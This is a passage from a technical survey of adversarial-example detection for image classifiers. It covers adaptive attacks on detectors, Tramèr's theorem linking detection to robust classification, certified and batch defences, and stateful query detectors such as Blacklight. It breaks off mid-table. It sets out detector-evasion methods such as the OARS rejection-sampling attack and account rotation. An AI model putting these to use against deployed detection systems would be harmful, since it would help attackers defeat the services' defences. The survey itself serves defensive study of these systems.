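| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy | 49% | 39% | 91% |
| USAD, which combines them | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The attack was clearly more effective than the oblivious one. It made the variance discrepancy nearly useless for small windows, although that measure had previously been perfect on its own. Zhou and colleagues argue that an attacker can easily restore the normal spread of features but has more trouble restoring a normal response to noise while keeping the input misclassified. They also see an advantage in the batch approach, since a larger window recovers much of the lost detection.

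It is less clear why USAD did so much better than either of its parts. Perhaps an attacker can't suppress both signals at once. Or the combined statistic may have been harder for the attack to minimise, a difficulty that made earlier defences with several components look strong. Running the attacks designed for each part against the combination, and trying different weights, would help to show which explanation is right. An attacker could also match each image in a window to the features of a different clean image, so that the window has about the same spread of features as a clean one.

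The results give detection rates but not the share of adaptive images that still fooled the classifier. If evading detection made many of these images fail to fool the classifier, USAD would be more useful than the rates suggest. Attacks are also easier to detect when a window contains nothing else. An adaptive attacker could mix in clean images, which already made USAD miss most windows in the test where the attacker did not know about the detector.

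#### GraphRectify

Many detectors use a classifier's internal features, so they stop working when the owner replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* adapts an existing detector to the new classifier. It converts features from four layers into points in a shared space, models the relations between them, and learns a limited correction that makes the new classifier's features resemble those the detector was designed for.

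The attacker knows both the new classifier and the adapted detector and maximises

$$\lambda_{\text{cls}}\,L_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta)-\lambda_{\text{det}}\,L_{\text{det}}(x+\delta),$$

where L_cls is the classifier's loss, and L_det is a loss that grows as the detector becomes more certain of an attack. The L∞ budget is 8/255. Four versions of the attack take 1, 20, 40 and 100 steps. During training, by contrast, the detector sees only attacks on the classifier.

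The main result is that, under these attacks, adapted detectors had a higher overall AUC than detectors trained from scratch on the new classifier, though the two were close when very little training data was available. This supports reusing detectors, but it is weaker evidence about whether either kind is safe to rely on. The average also includes the single-step attack, which no capable adaptive attacker would choose. A stronger test would add feature matching, the obvious method against a detector that relies on internal features, and check whether results change beyond 100 steps. The test of COBRA was much more demanding in this respect.

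#### Signature-guided training

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) include adaptive attacks in training. They keep the original classifier and train a copy of it, called the verifier, to check its labels. The anomaly score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8.

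Training uses projected gradient descent to search for images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class and that the verifier also fails to label correctly. Another term in the search objective favours images whose activations resemble the "signature" of clean images of the wrong class. The verifier is then trained to give these images their original labels.

In the tests, the attacker knows both networks and attacks them together. The table gives results for projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and for a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 budget of 3. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs of everyday objects and animals.

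| Dataset | Budget | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.79 | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.65 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | L∞ | 0.81 | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| SVHN | L2 | 0.72 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | L∞ | 0.80 | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| STL-10 | L2 | 0.88 | 47.2% | 62.0% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the same L∞ attack on the verifier and on older scores, and the verifier performed far better. On CIFAR-10, every attack evaded a simplified Mahalanobis detector, more than 99% evaded a detector based on the classifier's confidence, and about 57% evaded the verifier at the thresholds set for deployment. Even so, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, 21.5% recall at a 1% false-positive rate would give a precision of about 2%.

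The L2 attack almost completely defeated the verifier on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. At a 5% false-positive rate, the verifier flagged attacked images about half as often as clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take this as a limit on how well the defence carries over to a different kind of change, but the L2 attack was also allowed larger changes. An L∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of at most 1.74, well below the L2 attack's limit of 3. For STL-10 photographs, which have nine times as many pixels at their original size, the maximum is 5.2. If the networks received them at that size, the L2 attack had the tighter limit, which would help to explain the verifier's better result on STL-10.

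The signatures contributed little to detection. Without them, the verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ attack was higher, at 0.83, though its accuracy on clean images was lower. Detection depended mainly on training against adaptive attacks, and removing that training in a separate comparison reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.01. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, and the system raises an alarm when its prediction differs from the ordinary classifier's.

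This is the most informative of the four adaptive tests. It reports recall at fixed false-positive rates, attacks each detector through its own score, and confirms that every counted attack reached its wrong label within the budget. Three L∞ attacks gave nearly identical results, but they have similar objectives and could all miss the same weakness. The paper doesn't report recall against an oblivious attacker, so the drop in recall due to adaptation is unknown. The test also assigns the wrong class in advance, with equal numbers of attacks for each class. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the class-specific detectors, and would probably evade the verifier more often.

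### How many attackers are adaptive

Most real attackers may never try any of this. Apruzzese and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers usually get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that researchers should base their assumptions about attackers on costs. In one of their cases, the commercial phishing detector that NIST describes, attackers cropped, masked and blurred images. This adds to Miller and colleagues' argument that few outsiders can learn a detector's details.

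A detector can still be useful even if an attacker with full access can break it. A bank that keeps its detector's design secret and never returns the anomaly score may face very few people able to mount an adaptive attack, and some of those may choose an easier target. Such a bank benefits from making attacks even modestly harder, and recall against ordinary fraud matters more to it than recall against specialists.

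The objection that real attackers don't compute gradients also applies to the usual oblivious tests. In most academic papers, the oblivious attackers compute gradients too, using the classifier's weights. If real attackers crop logos instead, a detector's 95% recall against projected gradient descent is weak evidence of how many of them it would catch. A defender who relies on this objection needs tests on the crude changes that real attackers make.

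The objection is also weaker for detectors built on public models. Anyone can download CLIP, and the code for GeoDetect is public, so an attacker can reconstruct nearly everything except the clean images used for comparison. In GeoDetect's test, attackers without those images still cut the nearest-neighbour AUC from 1.00 to between 0.61 and 0.74. In the 2017 tests, too, attackers who trained their own copy of a detector did nearly as well as those who had the original.

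Simple tactics are common partly because they work, so a detector that stopped them would give attackers a reason to switch to harder ones. If a detector catches 95% of attacks by oblivious attackers and none by adaptive ones, and one attack in ten is adaptive, its overall recall is 85.5%. But adaptive attackers probably have the most to gain, and if their attacks account for half of the potential harm, the detector prevents less than half of the total.

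## Robust detection compared with robust classification

Adaptive attacks defeated most of the detectors that researchers re-examined. The designs may have been poor, or detection may be hard in general. Many researchers turned to detection because it looked easier than robust classification, which has proved hard. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that one can turn a detector that withstands changes up to size ε into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 equally well, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. If one ignores computing time, detection is therefore easier only by a factor of two in the size of the change.

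### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses robust accuracy with detection, the measure that Tramèr and colleagues applied to the class-specific detectors. Let f stand for the classifier and detector together, so that f(x) is either a category or ⊥, which means "reject". The system is robust on a clean example x with correct label y if

$$f(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon,$$

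where d is the distance. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean examples that meet both conditions. Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure, so a system can't score well by rejecting everything. Ordinary robust accuracy has the same definition without the option to reject.

Tramèr's classifier first runs the detector on the input. If the detector accepts it, the classifier outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that point's label. If there is no such point, it guesses a label.

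To see why this works, take a clean example x on which the detector is robust, and let an attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other point x′ in the search area satisfies the triangle inequality:

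$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

So every accepted point that the search can find lies within ε of x and has the correct label. The new classifier is therefore robust to changes of ε/2 on every example where the detector was robust to changes of ε. Its accuracy on clean inputs is at least as high as before.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, ε is 2, and the clean input is 0 with label A. The detector accepts everything from −0.5 to 0.5 with label A and rejects everything else from −2 to 2. An attacker moves the input to 0.9, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches within a distance of 1, from −0.1 to 1.9. The only accepted points in that range are from −0.1 to 0.5, so it recovers label A. This can fail if the attacker moves the input by more than 1. For example, if the detector also accepts 2.1 with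 label B and the attacker moves the input to 1.2, the search covers 0.2 to 2.2 and could return either label.

The same relation holds for error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped digits, because turning one valid word into the other takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest valid word. If one flip turns 000 into 010, the receiver correctly chooses 000, but if two flips turn 000 into 011, the receiver wrongly chooses 111. Clean inputs correspond to the valid words, and attacks correspond to the flips.

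### The converse and its cost

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to ε/2 yields a detector robust to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different label. Suppose an attacker moves a clean input by at most ε. The point halfway between the clean and attacked inputs is within ε/2 of both, so the robust classifier labels it correctly. If the attacked input has a wrong label, the two labels differ and the detector rejects it. Such a halfway point always exists for the L2 and L∞ distances.

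This conversion reduces clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects every clean input within ε/2 of a decision boundary. The detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the models on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests robust classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93.6% of clean photographs correctly, and 75.28% under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Converted into a detector for changes up to 16/255, it would reject at least 18% of clean photographs. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, its precision would be at most about 0.5%.

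Robust accuracy with detection is therefore a poor guide to precision. It counts one failure for a clean example if the system rejects that example or lets through an attack on it, and it does not account for how rare attacks are.

### Checking published claims

Claims about robust detection are hard to judge because most detectors are new and few people have attacked them. By contrast, researchers have attacked adversarially trained classifiers for years and know roughly how robust they are. Tramèr used the theorem to turn detection claims into classification claims, then compared the results with the best classifiers.

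Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy with detection, but readers can get a bound on it from more common figures:

$$\text{robust error}\le \text{false-positive rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{ordinary error}.$$

The miss rate is one minus recall, and the ordinary error is the share of clean inputs the classifier gets wrong. A detector that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%, so it gets no credit. The bound may count the same example twice, so the true claim can be stronger than the calculated one.

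Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of up to 19% for their CIFAR-10 detector, against adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4. Adding the ordinary error of 5% gives a robust error of at most 44%, or a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The theorem implies that a classifier with the same robust accuracy exists at a budget of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

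The same detector's MNIST result is even less plausible. The budget was 8.9, more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often substitute a clean image of another digit, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

Tramèr checked 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table compares five of these claims with the best classifiers of 2022 and with more recent figures from Bunzel's survey. The survey doesn't cover these exact budgets, but a larger budget can only lower a classifier's robust accuracy, so its figures for smaller budgets give upper limits for three of them.

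| Detector | Dataset | Claimed accuracy with detection | Implied classifier's budget | Best classifier, 2022 | Best classifier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 56% | L2, 2 | 10% | no figure |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 90% | L2, 0.85 | 66% | at most 87% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% | L∞, 10/255 | 59% | at most 75% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 76% | L∞, 5/255 | 30% | at most 62% |
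| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 66% | L∞, 4/255 | 79% | at least 79% |

Classifiers have improved since 2022 but still fall short of the claims in the second, third and fourth rows. It is unclear whether they also fall short of the first, because the survey has no figure for an L2 budget near 2.

This check can identify implausibly strong claims, but a claim that passes may still be false. *The Odds are Odd*, in the last row, made a claim that was modest by this standard, yet adaptive attacks later reduced its detector's recall to zero.

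It is also somewhat unfair to some of the papers, because Tramèr treats the results as estimates of the worst case, while most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Miller and colleagues, whose detector is one of the 12, think attackers are unlikely to know the detector, and they did not claim robustness to every possible change. For papers like theirs, the check shows that the recall figures almost certainly don't hold in the worst case, though they may still be correct for the attacks tested.

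### Certified detectors

Certified defences prove, for individual inputs, that no change within the budget can succeed, so their guarantees don't depend on the strength of the test attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier completes the proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that certified accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under actual attacks. It can be much lower, because an input may be safe even if the verifier can't prove it.

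A common way to prove robustness is interval bound propagation. The verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel can take within the budget, then works out the range of every quantity in each layer up to the output. For example, if one value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference z lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no attack within the budget can succeed. But the ranges become too wide over many layers because the method treats related quantities as independent. For example, it would put z − z between −0.4 and 0.4, although z − z is always zero.

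Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) extended this method to detection by adding an "abstain" output to the network. The verifier then has to show, for every wrong label k, that

$$\min_{x'}\ \max\big(z_y(x')-z_k(x'),\; z_a(x')-z_k(x')\big)\ge 0,$$

where x′ ranges over all allowed changes and z_y, z_k and z_a are the scores of the correct label, the wrong label and the abstain output. Either the correct label or "abstain" must always score at least as high as the wrong label.

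*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) used several abstain outputs, because a single one may not suit all attacked images. Networks tended to use only a few, so the researchers added a training penalty for unused outputs. Certified accuracy was more than 5% higher on CIFAR-10 and 2% higher on MNIST than with a single abstain output.

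Abstaining also raised the error on clean images. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.4, this error was 5.0%, compared with 2.3% for a classifier trained with interval bounds and no abstain output. Abstaining reduced the success rate of projected gradient descent by about the same amount, from 6.7% to 3.9%, so it increases the overall error if attacks are rare.

Tramèr compared certified detectors with certified classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found almost exactly the factor of two between their perturbation budgets at similar accuracy. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector had a certified accuracy of 37% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%.

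The match is striking, but it rests on only two pairs of numbers, and both systems relied on interval bounds, so they may have shared weaknesses. Tramèr also concedes that the theorem means less here, because a verifier with unlimited computing time could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget. A slow classifier with better certified accuracy would therefore not be surprising. The classifier in this comparison is also out of date. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 now come from Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

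### Where the theorem does not apply

The classifier in the theorem has to search for an accepted point, and no practical method is guaranteed to find one for a deep network. A good detector may therefore imply nothing surprising, since robust classification might be easy with unlimited computing time. Tramèr replies to this objection that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. The theorem's classifier also needs no more training data than the detector, and uses its extra computing time only when it labels an input. This argument from experience is reasonable, but nobody has proved that more computing time can't help.

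Detecting an alteration can be much easier than correcting it. If a camera attaches a digital signature to each photograph, the receiver can reject an altered photograph at once but can't restore the original. This is consistent with the theorem, because other photographs that match the signature almost certainly exist within the budget, and they count under the definition of robustness even though no attacker could find one. Miller and colleagues point out that standard encryption would stop an attacker who intercepts inputs on their way to the classifier.

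The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so it does not cover adversarial patches. A patch is a rectangular block of pixels that an attacker may change freely, and its size is the number of pixels in it. Suppose one attacked version of a 32 by 32 pixel image has a 5 by 5 patch in the top left corner, and another has one in the bottom right corner. Each version is 25 pixels away from the original, so the triangle inequality would allow them to be at most 50 pixels apart. But a single patch that turns one version into the other must cover the whole image, which is 1,024 pixels. The theorem therefore leaves open whether patches are much easier to detect than to classify correctly.

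The theorem also does not limit recall against oblivious attackers. They produce only a few of the possible changes, and a detector may catch nearly all of these while missing others. The proof applies only to a detector that handles every change within ε, because otherwise the search could end at a point that the detector wrongly accepts.

### Charging for rejections

Robust accuracy with detection counts rejecting any altered input as a success, however slight the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) objects that this rewards systems that an attacker can easily provoke into rejecting. One MNIST system, CCAT, rejected only 1.8% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.4. But Chen and colleagues could make it reject 99.3% of test images with changes of 0.02 or less. An attacker could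 use such changes to deny service or cause alarm fatigue.

They propose to count a rejection as an error if the change is no larger than αε, where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is robust accuracy with detection, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy. For two-class problems they prove that a system which rejects inputs within δε of a classifier's boundary has a robust error no higher than the classifier's own robust error at the budget

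$$\varepsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon\}.$$

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, this budget is ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. If the system must also label changes up to ε/2 correctly, the best choice is δ = 1/4, and the classifier must withstand changes of 3ε/4. This reduces the advantage of detection from a factor of 2 to 4/3. Chen and colleagues found simple examples that meet the bound exactly, so no method can improve on it in every case.

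Their own defence applies this idea by using projected gradient descent to search for a different label very close to the input, and it rejects the input if it finds one. They tested it with a combination of adaptive attacks, some designed to provoke rejections and others to get a wrong label accepted. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the better of two versions had a robust accuracy with detection of 57%, compared with 50% for rejecting inputs on which the same kind of classifier had low confidence. Both systems rejected about 5% of the clean images that they would otherwise have labelled correctly. The result stayed at 57% when rejecting an input changed by up to a tenth of the budget counted as an error, whereas CCAT fell from 28% to zero. Rejection can therefore add some robustness against adaptive attackers, but at 16/255 even the better version reached only 22%.

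### Guarantees for abstaining on a batch

All these results assume that the attacker makes a limited change and that the system judges each input alone. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops both assumptions. The attacker may submit any inputs, and the defender sees a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding which to reject. The defender needs the batch because an attacker who finds one misclassified input could otherwise submit it repeatedly. In a batch, the repeated inputs form a suspicious cluster.

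Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier h in the usual way, then searches for a second classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. The method works because the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers the search could find. If h were wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue.

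With probability at least 1 − p, the share of the batch that the system accepts and mislabels and the share of unaltered inputs that it rejects are each at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1p .$$

Here n is both the number of training examples and the number of inputs in the batch. D is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that mark one interval on a line as positive have a VC dimension of 2. They can label two points in every way, but with three points they can't mark the outer two as positive and the middle one as negative.

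For D = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 6%. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, a false-positive rate of 6% would mean about 60 false alarms for every attack. For deep networks, D could easily be in the millions. If D is one million, the bound falls below 100% only when the training set and the batch each contain more than 50 million examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee that the sum of the two error rates shrinks much faster than the square root of D/n. The guarantee also assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the permitted class and stays the same between training and use.

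Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, return to limited changes. They combine access to the batch with Tramèr's way of building a detector from a classifier. If clean inputs lie at least 2ε from the boundary, access to the batch alone gives a guarantee against changes of up to ε, and the combination gives one against changes of up to 3ε. The guarantee holds only if the method finds a suitable classifier, and it may not. A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the best ordinary classifier they cite had 66.6%. The best classifier in Bunzel's survey now has 75.28% without rejecting anything or waiting for a batch.

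Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) bring computing power back into the theory in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* Their defender publishes a classifier and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps the rule's random choices secret. The defence succeeds if the classifier labels most of an attacker's batch correctly, or if the rule flags the batch at a noticeably different rate than it flags natural inputs. They prove that every classification task a defender can learn with limited resources has either such a defence or a single attack that fools every defender. The winning side needs roughly the square of its opponent's computing resources.

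Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply here, because the attacker may submit arbitrary inputs and the rule only has to flag the batch at an unusual rate. The guarantee is also far weaker than a working detector would need. In one numerical example, a defence succeeds if it mislabels no more than 54% of the attacker's inputs, or if its flag rate differs from the usual rate by at least 0.1 percentage points. Gluch and colleagues use public-key encryption to construct a task where the universal attack exists, but their result doesn't settle whether the attack or a defence exists for photographs.

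## Detecting an attack from a series of queries

Most adaptive attacks on single-input detectors use gradients, which an attacker can compute exactly only with access to the model's weights. An attacker who uses a classifier through an online service sees only its answers, and usually has to send many slightly different versions of an image to learn which changes help the attack. Stateful detection looks for this pattern by storing a compact record of each query, comparing new queries with the stored ones, and flagging a query or an account when too many match.

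The NES attack shows why such queries resemble each other. It adds random noise patterns u₁ to uₙ to the current image x and uses the losses it observes to estimate the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L\approx\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i,$$

where σ sets the size of the noise. Patterns that raise the loss get more weight, so the average points in a direction that raises it. The attack takes a small step in that direction and starts again. NES needs the classifier's scores, but other attacks, such as HopSkipJump and Boundary, work from the label alone by searching along the decision boundary.

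In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight such attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The attacks averaged between about 9,000 and 67,000 queries, and consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen clean images.

Tramèr's theorem, which shows how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier, does not cover stateful detection. The proof relies on searching near an input for a point that the detector accepts, so the detector's decision on each point must be fixed. A stateful detector may accept an image and then reject a near-copy a minute later. With an empty memory, it accepts every input, including adversarial ones, so the search would add no robustness. The defence leaves the classifier as vulnerable as before and only tries to stop attackers from finding adversarial inputs.

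### Watching each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the idea. Their detector uses a network h that gives similar features to images that look alike. For each query it finds the k most similar earlier queries from the same account, with k = 50, and computes

$$S(x)=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|h(x)-h(x_i)\|_2 .$$

The detector uses the nearest-neighbours score with its sign reversed, because a query is now suspicious when it is too close to earlier ones. If the score exceeds the threshold, the service bans the account.

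*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that the detector can raise at most one alarm per group of k + 1 queries, because it works on whole groups. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the detector raised its first alarm after 52 to 54 queries on average but flagged only 1.0% to 2.1% of all attack queries. Attackers who opened a new account after each ban succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, the same rates as without the detector.

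Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, completed six kinds of attack against the defence, using an average of 2 to 21 accounts for each. Banning accounts after fewer queries would force attackers to use more accounts, but they say it would also drastically increase false alarms.

### Blacklight's shared memory

Blacklight compares each query with those from all users, so opening new accounts does not help. It makes a fingerprint of each image in three steps:

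1. It shifts every pixel value by a secret random amount and rounds the result to steps of 50 brightness levels.
2. It lines up the values in a row and computes a hash of every run of 20 neighbouring values. A hash is a number that changes unpredictably if any value in the run changes.
3. It keeps the 50 highest hashes, out of 3,053 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Blacklight flags a query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier query. The service then refuses to answer but leaves the account open. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB, and comparison time hardly depends on how many are stored.

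If two queries differ by one brightness level in every value, about one value in 50 crosses a rounding border. If the crossings are independent, a run of 20 values stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about 33 of the 50 hashes match and Blacklight flags the second query. If the queries differ by four levels, the probability falls to 0.92²⁰, or 19%, so only about nine hashes match and Blacklight doesn't flag the second query. An attacker can therefore evade Blacklight by spacing queries further apart, but the answers then locate the decision boundary less precisely.

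In tests on four image classifiers, Blacklight detected every attack. It flagged at least 96% of the queries from seven of the eight attacks, usually starting within the first eight queries. For the Boundary attack, it flagged 95% on ImageNet but only 64% on the other three datasets. Rejecting the flagged queries stopped every attack from succeeding within 100,000 queries.

Li and colleagues also told attackers the rounding step and the length of the runs. These attackers could get their queries accepted, but only by adding so much noise that the answers no longer guided the search.

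### Similar queries from honest users

Honest users also send similar images. Li and colleagues measured how often Blacklight flagged them.

| Clean queries | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| One million ImageNet photographs | 0.37% |
| Flickr photographs found with the same keyword | 0.37% on average, from 0.03% to 1.01% |
| Frames from videos of faces | 1.74% |

They first removed pixel-identical copies, including 33,227 of the 587,137 video frames. Blacklight would flag all of these copies, which would raise the rate for video to about 7%. A service could safely exempt exact copies if its classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, because an attacker would learn nothing new from repeating a query. But the exemption would not cover an image that someone has cropped slightly or saved in another format.

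Precision works differently here because one attack can involve thousands of queries. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, 10,000 of them from an attack, and Blacklight flags 97% of those 10,000. If the false-positive rate is 0.37%, 73% of alarms are real; if it is 1.74%, only 36% are. On a day without an attack, every alarm is false, and the service rejects 3,700 clean queries at the lower rate or 17,400 at the higher one.

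These rejections mostly affect certain users, such as the owner of a security camera or someone who keeps resubmitting a scan. A detector that bans accounts could also cut off a company that sends all its customers' pictures through one account. If the detector keeps one memory for all users, one person's upload can cause another's to be rejected, for example when many people submit versions of a popular picture. An attacker could cause such rejections on purpose by submitting near-copies of images that honest users are likely to send.

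The false-positive rate also depends on how busy the service is. Each stored query is another chance of a false match, so storing ten times as many queries would raise the false-positive rate nearly tenfold, as long as matches are independent and the rate stays low. A rate measured on a million images may be far below the rate on a large social network.

A looser matching rule catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. When Li and colleagues let attackers make very large changes to images, Blacklight detected only 40% of Boundary attacks on CIFAR-10. Lowering the required number of matching hashes from 25 to 15 raised this to 95%, but the false-positive rate rose from about zero to 0.74%. Detection of HopSkipJump attacks stayed at 40%.

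Designers have mostly chosen the features and the threshold by trial and error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of features. Designers could use these limits to tell when further tuning is pointless.

### An attack that learns from rejections

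An attacker learns from every rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues use this in an attack called oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS). To adapt NES, the attacker searches for the smallest noise level that usually avoids rejection. The attacker starts midway between a low and a high limit and sends 20 noisy copies of the image. If the service rejects too many, the attacker tries more noise, and otherwise less, halving the range each time. The search takes about ten rounds.

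The attack then proceeds at that noise level and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. OARS adjusts its step size and its search for the decision boundary in the same way. It does not need to know which detector the service uses.

The table gives success rates against Blacklight on 100 images per dataset and the average number of queries in successful attacks. None of these attacks succeeded without OARS.

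| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10 | Queries | ImageNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

At typical prices for online services, the additional queries cost between less than $1 and about $18 per adversarial image.

Feng and colleagues relaxed Blacklight's threshold by the equivalent of requiring 15 matching hashes instead of 25. The false-positive rate on about a million small photographs rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, which would mean rejecting 7,000 more clean queries for every million received. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because OARS spaced its queries further apart.

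A service could hide its rejections by returning random labels. Feng and colleagues object that an attacker may recognise random labels from their distribution, and that the service can give an unaltered image the wrong label.

A defence can also distort the scores but keep the label. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke an earlier method of this kind by switching the direction of the search whenever it stalled. This lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their own method held up better, but it does not protect against attacks that use only labels.

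### Adding the history of the scores

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) combine a looser match with a second test meant to avoid flagging honest users. The first phase rounds pixel values more coarsely than Blacklight does, adds more randomness, and groups similar queries into series. Once a series has 15 queries, the second phase examines the probability that the classifier assigned to the first query's label for each query. In an attack, this probability tends to drift because each query builds on earlier answers. Lee, Fang and Chang expect it to vary independently across clean images.

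They check for drift with the Ljung–Box test, which computes

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_j^{\,2}}{n-j},$$

where n is the number of queries, ρ̂ⱼ is the correlation between scores j queries apart, and m is the largest gap considered. With 15 queries and m = 1, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6, which a series without any pattern would reach only about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 gives 1.6, which happens by chance about 20% of the time. The system flags a series if this probability is below 2.5%.

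The table shows how many of 100 series of each kind the systems flagged on ImageNet, with 50 queries per series.

| Series | Blacklight | Blacklight, retuned | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight's 18 false alarms on unrelated photographs are about as many as one would expect. At a false-positive rate of 0.37% per image, 17% of users who send 50 images would have at least one wrongly rejected.

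The new system's results on camera stills are a large improvement, but real footage may be harder. A car driving towards a camera could change the scores steadily, much as an attack does. The system raised no false alarms, which is surprising because the second test should flag about one in 40 patternless series.

In a longer stream that mixed attacks with clean images, the reported false-positive rate on ImageNet was 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight. Lee, Fang and Chang define both this rate and recall as shares of the flagged queries, but then the two should add up to 100%, and they do not. If 6% is instead the share of clean queries that were flagged, which is the usual definition, and one query in 100 belongs to an attack, precision is about 14% even with perfect recall. Camera stills made up more than a quarter of the clean images in this test, so a service that receives fewer of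 them might do better.

#### The test against OARS

Lee, Fang and Chang ran two OARS attacks against the first phase alone, with 20 images per dataset and up to 50,000 queries per image. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Attack with OARS | Dataset | Blacklight | New system, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
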